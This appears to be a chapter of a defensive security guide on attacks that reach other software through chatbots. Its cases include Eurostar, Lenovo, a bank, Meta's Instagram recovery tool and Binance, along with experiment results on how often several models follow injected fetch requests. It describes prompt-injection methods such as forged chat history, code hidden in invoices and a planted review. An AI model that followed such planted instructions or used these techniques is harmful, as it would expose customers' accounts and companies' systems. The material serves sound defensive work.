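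Large companies make similar mistakes. In June 2025 the British security firm Pen Test Partners reported four flaws in the website chatbot of Eurostar, which runs trains through the Channel Tunnel, and it published them in December. *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025) is the fullest retelling.

Eurostar's design was more careful than that of the eight plugins. A content filter checked each new message, and the server could sign messages that passed. But the browser sent the whole conversation back at every turn, and the server verified only the newest message. Ross Donald, who led the firm's testing, altered an earlier message and sent a harmless new one, so the model read text that the filter had not checked. He used this to make the chatbot reveal its system prompt and the name of the underlying model.

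Signing messages prevents forgery only if the server checks every signature. Each signature must also tie the message to its conversation and its position there, or a visitor could reorder genuine messages or copy them from another chat. Keeping the history on the server is a better choice because it avoids these problems.

Two of the flaws lay outside the model. The chat window displayed web code from the chatbot's replies without cleaning it, so Donald could make the chatbot send back code that ran in his own browser. The server also accepted any text, even a simple word, as the ID of a conversation or message. Donald warned that the two flaws together might allow one visitor's code to run in another visitor's chat. He didn't test this, and Pen Test Partners said it had not tried to access other people's conversations.

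The chatbot answered general questions and had no link to bookings or accounts. A Eurostar spokesperson said that it had no access to other systems and that no sensitive customer data was at risk (City AM, *Eurostar's new AI chatbot left customers exposed*). Donald agreed that his prompt injection hadn't exposed anyone else's data. He was more worried about what would happen if Eurostar later connected the same chatbot to personal details.

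This led to an argument about whether the flaws counted as vulnerabilities. A developer of an open-source tool for testing LLM applications said most did not. On this view, a vulnerability lets an attacker cross a security boundary and do demonstrated harm, such as reading or changing another customer's booking. Getting past the filter of a help chatbot with no powers only lets visitors steer a model they could already steer. The developer also said that system prompts needn't be secret, since some AI companies publish theirs, and that code that runs only in the attacker's own browser is a minor bug, which programmes that pay for reports of flaws commonly exclude. The developer agreed that Eurostar should stop displaying raw web code, and thought the firm's general advice was sound.

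Both sides have a commercial interest. Pen Test Partners sells expert security testing, and finding four flaws at a well-known brand is good publicity for that service. The critic sells a tool that automates much of the same work. Such a tool turns up many odd replies, so its users benefit from a definition that separates them from serious findings.

The critic has the better case on the harm that Pen Test Partners showed, but a weaker one on the filter. Eurostar installed the filter to control what reached the model, and it failed to do that, regardless of what the chatbot could do at the time. If the company had added a refund tool the next month, the same faulty code would have become dangerous. A buyer can reasonably give such a flaw low priority for now and fix it before the chatbot gets access to anything else.

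Companies do pay for chatbot flaws when a researcher can show a concrete effect. *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* (Heaton, 2026) describes how Inti De Ceukelaire of the security company Intigriti earned more than $50,000 in rewards from a few weekends of testing customer service chatbots. In the clearest example, a chatbot could email customers a copy of their chat, and an outsider could use this feature to send fraudulent messages from the company's own address, although no customer records leaked.

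Eurostar's handling of the report caused a separate dispute. Pen Test Partners wrote to the company's address for reporting flaws on 11 June 2025 and again a week later, but got no answer. Security.NL's *Kwetsbaarheden in AI-chatbot maakten omzeilen van guardrails mogelijk* recounts that after almost a month, the firm's managing partner, Ken Munro, contacted Eurostar's head of security on LinkedIn to ask whether the reports had arrived. The head of security replied that some people would see this as blackmail. Donald objected that blackmail requires a threat and that nobody had made one.

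Eurostar had meanwhile moved its reporting process to a new system and had no record of the first report. It later admitted overlooking the email and said it had fixed some of the problems, according to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers say Eurostar accused them of blackmail over AI chatbot flaw disclosure* (2025). It told City AM that it had promptly addressed any issues found in early testing. Willing reports that Pen Test Partners confirmed the fixes before publishing, but also quotes Donald as not knowing whether Eurostar had fully fixed every issue. The flaws stayed open longer because nobody was reading the mailbox, and Donald wondered how many other reports had been missed in the same way.

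### Free computing at the shop's expense

Viral stories about visitors using a support chatbot as a free LLM may be unreliable. In spring 2026, posts spread claiming that the support chatbots of McDonald's and Chipotle would write computer code. Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue* cites a source familiar with the matter who says that an internal McDonald's investigation found no evidence of this. Chipotle told the trade publication CIO that the post about its chatbot, Pepper, was "Photoshopped" and that Pepper didn't use generative AI. In June, however, Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* reported that a developer had worked out how Pepper's chat window communicates with its server, and that another developer, Rob Dezendorf, had then connected Pepper to a coding program. Chipotle soon changed the product to block this. Chipotle's denial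 conflicts with Gizmodo's report, and may have been hasty or true only of the particular screenshot.

There is better evidence of the practice elsewhere. Fast Company describes Reddit users who got past a simple keyword filter on Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, to use the underlying model for other things. Kaya and colleagues think the developers of the most popular plugin they studied added a coding ban to its new prompts because site owners had complained of real abuse.

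Some companies resell access to LLMs at a discount. They get this access from free trials, stolen credit cards and unprotected support chatbots, and pass each customer's request through whichever source is available, according to an investigation by Matt Lenhard that Willison (2026) summarised in July. Hackaday's *Cheap AI Token Resellers* (2026) puts their price at about a tenth of the normal one. A shop's chatbot in such a pool could receive a steady stream of requests from people with no connection to the shop.

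A single freeloader costs little. Nik Kale, a member of the industry group Coalition for Secure AI quoted by SoylentNews, estimates that a question about an order uses 200 to 300 tokens and a simple programming request more than 2,000. Long conversations cost more than their length suggests, because the model processes the whole history again at every turn. If each turn adds 300 tokens, a conversation of 50 turns contains 15,000 tokens, but the model processes about 380,000 in total (300 for the first turn, 600 for the second and so on). Some providers reduce this extra cost by charging less for text they have just processed.

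An attacker who wants to hurt the company can use a script to flood a chatbot service that charges by use, which runs up the company's bill. *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026) calls this "denial of wallet." The requests can look like those of a chatty customer, so a filter that searches for dangerous content would not detect them.

Limits on use work better here than trying to judge each visitor's intentions. *Let's burn some tokens* recommends a hard cap on the input and output tokens used in each session, a limit on how much each user can send in a given time, spending alerts, and an automatic cut-off. The server has to enforce these limits because the visitor controls the browser. It also has to count the conversation history, because a plugin that limits only the typed message will still accept an enormous forged history along with it.

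Each limit has a drawback. A visitor who reaches the session cap can open a new session, and anonymous visitors can change their network address. Requiring a login makes abuse harder but turns away people who only want to know the opening hours. A tight cap on replies can cut off a customer with a complicated problem. A site-wide cut-off that stops the chatbot when the month's budget runs out limits the bill, but it also lets an attacker put the chatbot out of service by using up the budget. Tarnfield could keep a separate allowance for logged-in customers, so that a flood of anonymous messages wouldn't stop Ruth from getting help with her tent.

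An opinion column, *This problem might not need a solution* (2026), suggests that companies may do best to ignore freeloaders and concentrate on serving customers well. That is probably right for occasional visitors with a programming question, since the remedies could cost more than the abuse. It's poor advice for dealing with resellers, who send traffic in bulk. They depend on getting tokens for almost nothing, so even modest obstacles can send them to an easier target. Hackaday reports that Lenhard also advises putting obstacles in their way.

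The law may do little to deter people from using a company's public chatbot for coding. Joseph DeMarco, a lawyer interviewed by Gizmodo, compared it to taking too many free samples in a supermarket and thought it unlikely to count as criminal hacking in the United States. A company would have a stronger case if it sued over a breach of its site's terms of use, but it would find it hard to prove much damage. Yafit Lev-Aritz, a law professor, thought Dezendorf took a greater risk by publishing instructions and inviting others to do the same to other companies.

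An attacker who obtains the secret key to the account behind a chatbot can use that account without going through the chat window, which bypasses any limits set in the chatbot. Kaya and colleagues found that one plugin, active on more than 130 sites, contacted OpenAI directly from the visitor's browser, which revealed the site owner's key to anyone who looked. Its maker had only partly fixed this after two warnings. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, reports that Google and its security firm Mandiant have warned about stolen access to LLMs, which in some cases led to fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day. Those victims were companies with much larger accounts than a typical plugin user. A small shop's loss would depend mainly on how much credit it had bought and whether it had set a spending limit with the provider.

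## What happens when a chatbot's output reaches other software?

Much of what a chatbot writes goes to another program before anyone reads it. Tarnfield's model writes an order number for a database, a request for the refund system and a reply for Ruth's browser. If one of these programs uses the model's text without checking it, anyone who can influence the model can influence that program too. Researchers have used this weakness to run code in a logged-in bank customer's browser and to reach servers that outsiders cannot contact directly.

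Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian use the term "LLM-mediated web attacks" for attacks that reach other software through a chatbot's output. The attacker's words enter through the chat or through something the chatbot reads. The model turns them into a database query, part of a web page, a web address or a command, and another component uses the result without checking it. The flaw is in that component and is usually of a type much older than chatbots. Web developers learned long ago to distrust text from visitors, but many trust text from the model, which reaches their code from their own servers. He, Wang and colleagues note in *TaintP2X* (2026) that a standard catalogue of software weaknesses now lists this mistake as "Improper Validation of Generative AI Output".

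### Database queries

Parameterised queries stop SQL injection only when a programmer has written the command in advance, so they can't help when a chatbot writes the whole command, as some do. For example, a sales manager might ask how many tents the shop sold in May, and the model would write an SQL query for the program to run.

In *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (2023), Rodrigo Pedro and colleagues studied chatbots that query databases, using LangChain, a toolkit for connecting models to other software. The chatbot's database account could read every table and run any type of command. A visitor could ask in plain English for everything in the users table, and the model would translate this into a working query. Prompt injection could override rules in the prompt against deleting or changing records. The team also showed that an attacker could plant a record in a jobs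 database that made the chatbot tell later visitors there were no vacancies.

Newer models resist this better. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tried similar techniques in 2026 without success. But a plain request for the users table involves no trickery, and a model may well comply unless its instructions forbid it.

Limiting what the database will do is a more dependable fix. The chatbot can use a read-only account with access to only the tables it needs. The program can also analyse each query before running it and reject any that go beyond an approved list. Table permissions alone would not protect Ruth, because her order is in the same table as everyone else's. Pedro and colleagues also proposed rewriting queries, which can restrict them to the current customer's rows. In preliminary tests on one application, their defences worked without slowing it down unacceptably.

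Tarnfield has a simpler option because its model needs to supply only an order number. The shop's programmers can write the query themselves, which makes parameterised queries effective again.

### Replies that a browser runs as code

A web page can contain code as well as text, and the browser runs that code with the permissions of whoever is logged in. If a site displays a stranger's text without first disabling any code in it, that code runs too. This attack is called cross-site scripting, or XSS. The code can often copy the session cookie, a token that proves the browser has logged in. Anyone who has the cookie can use the account without a password.

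Eurostar's chat window had this flaw, but the testers ran code only in their own browser. At the computer maker Lenovo, such code could reach an employee. *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025), from the news site Cybernews, describes how the site's researchers attacked Lena, a customer service chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. They sent one message of about 400 characters that asked an ordinary question about a laptop, then requested an answer that included web code. Lena's reply contained the code, and Lenovo's server saved it unchanged in the conversation history. When someone opened the conversation, the code sent that person's session cookie to the researchers' server.

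An attacker would then ask to speak to a human. The support agent who took over would open the saved conversation, and the same code would run in the agent's browser, inside Lenovo's support system.

Cybernews captured session cookies this way and reported that transferring the chat to a human agent exposed the agent's cookie too. It warned that an attacker could use that cookie to log in as the agent and read other customers' chats, but it doesn't describe doing so. It also suggested that an attacker might run system commands and install back doors, which it did not attempt. That claim is much more speculative, because browsers normally prevent a page's code from accessing the rest of the computer.

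According to ITPro's *Flaw in Lenovo’s customer service AI chatbot*, the researchers found and reported the flaw on 22 July 2025. Lenovo acknowledged the report on 6 August and had dealt with the flaw by 18 August. The company said the early warning allowed it to do so without putting customers at risk.

A company that buys its chatbot from a specialist may still have this problem. Cybernews found a similar flaw in the chatbot on the website of Yellow.ai, which sells chatbots to other companies. Yellow.ai responded that its production environment has different security settings, according to CX Today's *Yellow.ai’s Own Chatbot Got Tricked Into Generating Malicious Code, Reports*.

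An attacker may not need to use the chat. *Banking AI XSS* (2026), by the security firm Positive Security, describes a test of the new chatbot at the firm's own business bank. The chatbot displayed web code from a payee's name, and the testers had code running within two minutes. They then hid code in an invoice. When a customer uploaded the invoice and asked the chatbot to add the payee, the code ran in the customer's banking session. The bank had no browser rule to stop the page from loading code from outside servers. The testers' code fetched only the user's email address, but they say multi-factor authentication was the one remaining barrier to emptying the account.

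The testers also put code in the reference text of two one-cent transfers. Payment references can't contain the characters that mark web code, so this attack would almost certainly fail on an ordinary banking page. The testers spelled out the forbidden characters using permitted ones, and the chatbot put the code back together. In the video of this attack, the customer's own question repeats some of the instructions, so the video doesn't show that an innocent question would be enough. The bank at first classed the flaw as one that users could exploit only against themselves. It fixed the flaw two days after the original report, once the testers had explained it.

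The bank's repair appears to be output encoding, which converts special characters so that the browser shows them as text. A site has to do this everywhere a reply appears. Escape, a company that sells automated security testing, found the same flaw in the chat windows of two unrelated companies within weeks. Both windows used a common component for displaying formatted replies, with an add-on that turned any web code in a reply into a working part of the page. Removing the add-on is enough for most sites and leaves tables and links intact. But Escape warns that securing the chat window does not protect the support console or ticket dashboard where staff see the same conversation.

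### Several small flaws at one client

Starting from an account with few privileges, the French security firm Quarkslab combined this kind of flaw with three others to take over an administrator's account on a client's live system. To protect the client, Quarkslab describes the attack on a replica, an invented medical assistant that uses a different model.

The client set no limit on messages, so the testers could send the chatbot many automated prompts and look for odd replies. The chatbot would repeat web code, which the page then ran. At this stage the testers could attack only themselves. The login token was in a cookie without the standard setting that hides cookies from a page's code, so the repeated code could copy the token. Each conversation also had a predictable web address, and the server let any logged-in user open it without checking whose it was.

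An attacker could therefore plant code in a conversation and send a colleague the link to it. If an administrator clicked the link, the attacker received the administrator's token and full control of the platform. The attack also depended on deceiving a person into clicking.

A company that ranked these flaws one at a time could reasonably have given each a low priority. Quarkslab mainly recommended treating every reply as untrusted and encoding it before display, which would have stopped the attack at its source. Hiding the cookie would have helped less, since code running in an administrator's page can still use the page's controls. The missing ownership check needed fixing anyway, because it let users read one another's medical conversations without injecting any code.

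### Requests that only the server can make

A company's server can reach addresses that the public can't, such as administration pages accessible only from the machine they run on, or a cloud service that issues access credentials to the company's own programs. If a chatbot has a tool that fetches web addresses, an attacker can try to make it fetch one of these addresses, which is called server-side request forgery (SSRF).

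Mindgard's *TheLibrarian.io Internal Cloud Environment Access via web_fetch Tool* (2025) describes an AI assistant that refused to fetch internal addresses written in the usual way. It accepted the same addresses in a disguised form because it relied on the model to recognise them. PointGuard AI's *The Librarian AI Vulnerability* says there is no evidence that attackers exploited the flaw.

In other products, users could set up the requests themselves. According to SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Vulnerability Exposed Underlying Cloud Infrastructure*, the security engineer Jacob Krut obtained an access token for OpenAI's cloud systems while building a custom version of ChatGPT. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw. LibreChat, a free ChatGPT-like program that organisations can run themselves, had a similar flaw before version 0.8.1-rc2, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-66201* (2025). NVD's *CVE-2025-69222*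 lists 0.8.1-rc2 itself as vulnerable, because its default settings didn't restrict which services the chatbot could contact.

Checking addresses in code is better than having the model judge them, but the check has to be thorough. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio SSRF* reports that in 2024 researchers got past a block on internal addresses in Microsoft's tool for building chatbots and reached systems that its customers shared. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend that the model not supply addresses at all. It could output the name of a concert, for example, and the application's code would decide which address to contact. If a product must accept addresses, its code should convert them to a standard form before checking them and also check any redirects. Network rules can add a second barrier.

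### The TicketOracle experiment

To see how much the model matters, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built TicketOracle, a small web application that answers questions about concerts. Its chatbot has one tool, which fetches whatever address the model supplies. The same machine runs an administration interface that can list and delete users. Outsiders can't reach this interface, but the tool can, and the researchers deliberately left the addresses unchecked.

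They tested five scenarios. In the first four, the attacker types a request into the chat and gives the exact internal address:

- finding out whether a service is running on the machine
- reading users' personal details
- deleting a record and having the chatbot confirm it
- making a similar change through a page that returns an empty response, so that only the server's log shows what happened

In the fifth, the attacker hides the instruction in a concert review, and an innocent user then asks what people thought of the concert.

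The researchers ran each scenario ten times on seven models in April 2026. They also tested a stricter system prompt, which listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse all others. The stricter prompt stopped every typed attack, so the table gives its results only for the planted review. All figures are successes out of ten.

| Model | Find a service | Read user details | Delete, with confirmation | Change, empty response | Planted review, basic prompt | Planted review, stricter prompt |
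|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the basic prompt, typed attacks on the same application worked 40 times out of 40 with Llama and never with GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6. The choice of model therefore strongly affects whether an attacker can exploit the flaw, but it doesn't remove it. A company that switched from Claude to Llama to save money would expose the flaw without changing its own code.

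The exact scores are less reliable. All ten attempts took place in one conversation, so the model could read its earlier answers, and a score of ten or zero may largely reflect how the first attempt went. Claude's refusals to look for services shrank from long explanations almost to single words. The researchers also didn't tailor their requests to each model, so a zero doesn't mean that a persistent attacker would fail. Except in the empty-response scenario, they counted a success only if the chatbot repeated the result, so a deletion that it carried out but didn't mention would have counted as a failure.

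Some of the refusals make little sense as judgements of harm. GPT-oss deleted a record every time but never revealed user details. Gemini always made the change when the page confirmed it but never when the response was empty, though the damage would be the same.

The planted review succeeded against Llama ten times under the stricter prompt, up from six. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian attribute the increase to the prompt, but they had also rewritten the review for this test, adding a false notice that the list of permitted addresses had grown, so either change could explain the increase. The result does show that a list of permitted addresses can fail completely when it exists only as text in the prompt.

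### Other components that trust the model

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe eight classes of attack. They present database queries and displayed scripts as documented by earlier work, along with three others:

- **Template injection:** a program that fills in page templates treats part of the model's reply as an instruction and runs it on the server.
- **Command injection:** a tool that runs system commands also runs an extra one that the model has added because of text in a planted file.
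- **Missing ownership checks:** a chatbot looks up any order number it receives, and in one reported case it gave out other customers' email and delivery addresses.

They constructed the remaining three by analogy. One is server requests, although the Librarian and ChatGPT cases show that these flaws also occur in real products. The other two are as follows:

- **Cross-site request forgery:** a malicious web page makes a logged-in user's browser write a false entry into an AI assistant's memory, and the assistant relies on it later.
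- **XML external entities:** the model writes a document in XML, a common data format, that causes a badly configured program to include a private file.

### Are these just ordinary web bugs?

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian say that the model usually doesn't create the flaw. The nature of the repairs supports this, since encoding, database permissions and ownership checks all predate chatbots. Some break-ins at AI products don't involve the model at all. In early 2026 the security company Codewall got into Lilli, the consulting firm McKinsey's internal AI platform, through ordinary SQL injection. The Stack quotes Rajat Rai, a security director at another company, calling the causes "Classic AppSec [application security] failures". Rai added that the attack exposed 95 system prompts to tampering, which could have changed the chatbot's answers for every McKinsey employee.

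The bank transfer is the best evidence that models also make old flaws easier to reach. A rule about permitted characters blocked the usual route, but the chatbot provided another by decoding the text. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) gives the more general reason that other components often use a model's output automatically, without a person looking at it first.

These flaws can be hard to find with ordinary testing programs, which make small random changes to an input and check what happens. An agent, which is a program that lets a model choose and run tools, runs the right tool only if the request makes sense. In *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (2025), Liu, Zhang and colleagues therefore built a testing program that used an LLM to write suitable requests. It found 34 exploitable flaws in 14 of the 20 popular open-source agents they tested. When they replaced the LLM's requests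 with standard attack inputs and ready-made prompts, the program found only 19 of those flaws.

Fourteen of the 34 required extra tricks to get past the model's caution or the developer's instructions. Liu and colleagues found that developers often wrote a warning in the prompt where a few lines of code would have been safer. Strict checks in code, such as accepting only whole numbers, held up in their sample of places where the program had found no flaw.

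These flaws are less common in a broader sample. A scan of 4,772 open-source projects by He and colleagues found 101 suspicious paths from a model's output to a risky function, in 75 projects. Most led to functions that run code or commands, nine to server requests, and one to a database. The researchers reported 40 problems to developers, who had confirmed seven and fixed five by publication. The scan covered only Python projects and didn't look for replies displayed as web code, so it doesn't show how common flaws like Lenovo's are. Liu and colleagues had also picked agents that offered a web service, where such flaws matter most.

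Although the old fixes for these flaws still work, the old way of testing for them doesn't. Testing TicketOracle only by chatting with it, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the model, would have revealed nothing wrong, even though its tool would fetch any internal address. Tarnfield's testers should also send hostile input straight to the order lookup, the refund tool and the chat display, as if an attacker already controlled the model's output. These results will still hold when the vendor changes the model.

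## What can an attacker do when the chatbot has the power to act?

An attacker who can steer a chatbot can do whatever its tools allow, within the limits that other software enforces. In spring 2026, strangers took over as many as 20,225 Instagram accounts by giving an AI support tool their own email addresses and asking for password reset links. Meta, which owns Instagram, blames a missing check in code outside the tool. In October, thieves used one of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance's internal AI tools in stealing $6.34 billion from the company, but Binance didn't explain how in its first account.

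### Words without authority

In December 2023, a visitor to the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, told its chatbot to agree with everything customers said and to call each answer a legally binding offer. The visitor then asked for a new Tahoe SUV for one dollar, and the chatbot agreed. Screenshots spread widely, but the dealer didn't hand over a car. The chatbot could only write text, and a salesperson could still refuse the sale.

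If the dealer had connected the chatbot to a sales system that accepted whatever price the model wrote, the same conversation could have produced an order. The model would have been no easier to fool, but the dealer would have had to cancel a sale rather than just face embarrassment.

### The refund tool as a confused deputy

The programmer Norm Hardy described the original confused deputy in 1988. On a shared computer, a compiler (a program that translates code into a form the machine can run) had permission to write to the folder that held the billing records, because it kept its usage statistics there. It also let users choose a file name for its debugging output. One user entered the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The user had no right to change that file, but the computer checked only the compiler's permission.

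Tarnfield's refund tool has the same weakness. The shop's server checks that each request carries the vendor's credential, that the order exists and that the amount is under $200. Ruth's request for $180 passes. So does a request from a stranger who types Ruth's order number into the chat, because the model sends the tool the same message in both cases. The chatbot has the authority to issue refunds, but nothing outside the model checks whether the visitor may use that authority on this order.

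The stranger's gain depends on which details the model can fill in. If refunds always go back to the card that paid for the order, the stranger can cost Tarnfield $180 but can't collect it. But if Tarnfield lets the chatbot enter a different card for customers whose old one has expired, the stranger can give their own card and receive Ruth's refund. Honest customers make the same request every week, so the model can't easily identify the fraud from the wording.

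The $200 limit doesn't help much either, because it applies to each refund separately. Someone with 50 order numbers could take $9,500 in refunds of $190 each without needing an employee's approval.

Ordinary code can check that a refund goes only to the person who placed the order, using a customer number that comes from the login and that the model can't change. If Tarnfield put this rule in the system prompt instead, the model would need a way to identify the visitor. If it relied on what the visitor typed, the stranger could claim to be Ruth. Even if the vendor's server added the logged-in customer's name to the context, the model would have to compare it with the order correctly every time, including when visitors tried to persuade it to skip the check, which often worked in the tests of website plugins.

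This check wouldn't stop Ruth from lying about the pole to get a refund on her own order, but that kind of fraud existed long before chatbots. The check also wouldn't work for the help-desk email, because a person who writes to that address hasn't logged in, so there is no customer number to compare. The sender's name on an email is also easy to fake. If the chatbot can use the refund tool while it drafts replies, an email from anyone can set off a payment.

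### The Instagram takeovers

Meta announced its AI support assistant in December 2025 and promised that it would make account recovery faster and simpler, according to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026). In a March post quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta AI product marketed as boosting support and safety* (2026), Meta also said its AI support system could prevent an account takeover by noticing a login from a new place followed by a password change.

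The most detailed description of what went wrong is Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a data breach notice sent to Nebraska's attorney general on 5 June. The tool, High Touch Support, helped people who were locked out of their Instagram accounts. A user could ask it to send a password reset link to their email address. The system should have rejected the request if that address didn't match the one on the account, but because of a bug it sent the link anyway.

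Whoever received the link could choose a new password. They could then log in, unless the owner had switched on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from the owner's phone. An intruder who got in could potentially read private messages, see the owner's date of birth and contact details, and find linked accounts. Meta wrote it didn't know what information, if any, the intruders had looked at.

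The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) date the breach to 17 April and Meta's discovery of it to 31 May. They list 20,225 people affected, including 30 Maine residents. That is an average of up to 460 accounts a day over a little more than six weeks.

Meta calls its count an upper bound because of how it chose the accounts. It included accounts that had a password reset through the tool, lacked two-factor authentication, and had probably been entered by an unauthorised person. Meta could establish the first two from its records, but the third was a judgement, and some of the people who logged in may have been the rightful owners. An owner who had lost access to an old mailbox and gave the tool a new address might look much like an attacker. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, a report in the newsletter "this week in security", instead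 presents the figure as a minimum, saying that Meta had notified "at least" 20,225 people.

On the day it discovered the attacks, Meta switched off the tool, removed the faulty code and cancelled every reset link the code had produced, so attackers could no longer use links they had already received. Meta also made users of the affected accounts pass a security check before they could log in, and told them to reset their passwords. It promised to repair the address check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery systems across its other products.

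### Where press reports differ from the filings

Five days after Meta's letter, the New York Times story *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) reported a larger number from internal Meta documents. According to these documents, the flaw affected roughly 34,000 accounts, attackers breached 20,000 of them, and more than 3,500 lost their user names. The figure of 20,000 matches the filings, so the documents don't show that Meta under-reported the break-ins. Some headlines, including Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts*, blurred the difference between affected and breached accounts.

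Isaac and Tan don't say what happened to the other 14,000 accounts. Meta's count in the filings leaves out accounts with two-factor authentication, so attackers may have reset the passwords on many of these and then been unable to log in.

On 1 June Engadget reported that security researchers said the attack worked even on accounts with two-factor authentication, but Meta's letter contradicts this. The letter is the better source on this point. Meta has an interest in making the incident seem smaller, but it also has the login records, while the early reports relied heavily on screenshots and videos that hackers were passing around.

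It is less certain when hackers found the flaw. Engadget, citing 404 Media, which broke the story, reports that people on the messaging service Telegram had discussed it since March. The New York Times story gives May in its text but March in a photo caption, and GigaLaw's summary of the story, *Hackers Exploit Instagram Bug to Change Passwords for 34,000 Accounts*, also gives March. The first recorded break-in was on 17 April, which fits a discovery in March but not one in May. If March is right, the flaw circulated among hackers for about two months before Meta noticed.

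Reports also differ on what the chatbot did. Engadget and SecurityWeek say that attackers first had it link their own email address to the victim's account and then requested a reset. According to Meta, the reset link went directly to an address that was not linked to the account. A screenshot in the newsletter shows a person asking for a verification code to be sent to an unregistered address, which is closer to Meta's version.

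If the chatbot can replace the address on file, an attacker can have it do so first, and a later check will compare the attacker's address with itself and find a match. The system therefore has to verify the owner before changing the address as well as before sending a link.

The tool may have made one check. Engadget, citing the news site Neowin, reports that it considered the visitor's location, and that attackers used a VPN (a service that makes internet traffic appear to come from somewhere else) to appear near the owner. Location can be a useful warning sign, but here attackers could fake it.

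Meta's letter and its internal documents also give different impressions of how much the company switched off. Meta said in the letter that it disabled the support tool. The documents that Isaac and Tan saw record a decision to leave all products on and pause one experiment, a chat for people who had forgotten their Instagram password. Both can be true if that chat was the only way to reach the faulty code, but someone who read only the letter might think Meta had withdrawn its AI support more broadly.

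The damage varied widely. The attackers took over an Obama White House account that had been dormant since 2017 and posted political messages from it. Other reported victims included the cosmetics chain Sephora, the security company SimpliSafe and a senior official of the US Space Force. SecurityWeek mentions reports that criminals sold some of the high-profile accounts. Short or famous user names have resale value of their own, which helps explain why attackers changed so many of them.

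### Would an ordinary web form have failed too?

Meta maintains that the chatbot wasn't at fault. Meta wrote in its letter that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and that the bug was in a separate code path. Its spokesperson Andy Stone told the New York Times that some back-end checks had failed. Others describe the chatbot as central to the attack. The newsletter, for example, reported that hackers had repeatedly tricked it, which would make the attack prompt injection. Android Authority's view is closer to Meta's. It faults the verification around the model, because the system allowed a privileged action without controlling who could request it.

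One way to test these explanations is to imagine a plain web page in place of the chatbot, with boxes for a user name and an email address. The server sends a reset link for that account to that address without checking that they belong together. Anyone could still take over any account that lacked two-factor authentication, even with no model to trick. So the missing check was enough to cause the harm, as Meta says.

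A well-designed password reset page asks for a user name and sends the link to the address already on file, so visitors can't choose where it goes. If someone enters another person's user name, the owner just gets an unexpected email. Meta's recovery tool accepted an address from the person asking, so it needed a separate check. A programmer could make the same mistake on a web page, but it is more likely in a support chat, because people who contact support have often lost access to their old address and want to give a new one.

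Meta's statement that the tool worked as intended is therefore true, at most, of the part that held the conversation. Meta offered the public the whole recovery system, and that system gave strangers access to other people's accounts.

The case for calling it prompt injection is weaker. It depends on Meta's instructions to the model, which the letter doesn't include. If Meta told the model to pass each address on and leave the checking to the server, the model followed its instructions and nobody tricked it. If Meta told it to refuse unfamiliar addresses, the attackers did get it to break a rule. The requests in the published screenshots are plainly worded, which fits the first possibility at least as well as the second.

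Even if the second possibility is correct, a more obedient model would not have solved the problem. Some people who say they have lost their old mailbox are telling the truth, but a thief can write the same sentence, and a model that sees only the conversation can't tell them apart, however well it is trained. The missing access control explains the takeovers under either possibility, because a working check in the server would have kept an attacker from receiving a link even after fooling the model.

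The chatbot may still have made the fault harder to find. A tester checking a web form would try a wrong address early on, but a model's refusals can hide a missing check, as they could with TicketOracle. There is no evidence that this happened at Meta.

Android Authority points out that a human support worker might also approve a fraudulent request, but an automated system can repeat the mistake around the clock for anyone who finds the right prompt. The comparison is fair, but any automated system can repeat mistakes quickly, including the imaginary web form. Most support workers, though, would probably become suspicious by the tenth call in an hour asking to redirect a famous account. A company that replaces its support staff has to build a separate check for this, for example by counting how many resets go to new addresses.

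Closing the tool permanently would also make it harder for some people to recover hacked accounts. Meta says its automated support programs helped increase the number of users in the United States and Canada who recovered hacked accounts by 30% last year. A rule that links may go only to the address on file would shut out some of these people, since a hacker who takes over an account can change that address. They need another way to prove who they are, one that is harder to fake than a claim in a chat or an apparent location.

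### The AI tool in the Binance theft

Attackers also use AI tools that companies build for their own staff. Thieves took $6.34 billion from Binance on 29 October 2026. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, but North Korea rejects the accusation. Binance published its initial findings on 3 November. Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026) and Infosecurity Magazine's *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* both go through the findings step by step.

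The attack involved three engineers, whom Binance calls A, B and C. In June, Engineer A installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing software on Macs. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who worked on the company's wallets, the accounts that hold its cryptocurrency. In September they approached Engineer B with a fake job offer and got the engineer to download malicious code, presented as an interview exercise, onto a work computer.

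On 20 October the attackers used Engineer B's computer to reach an internal Binance AI tool, and through it took control of the computers of Engineers A and C. On A's computer they found a token, a digital pass that let its holder start new programs on Binance's servers. Nine days later they logged in to C's computer, used the credentials stolen from A and ran the program that began the theft.

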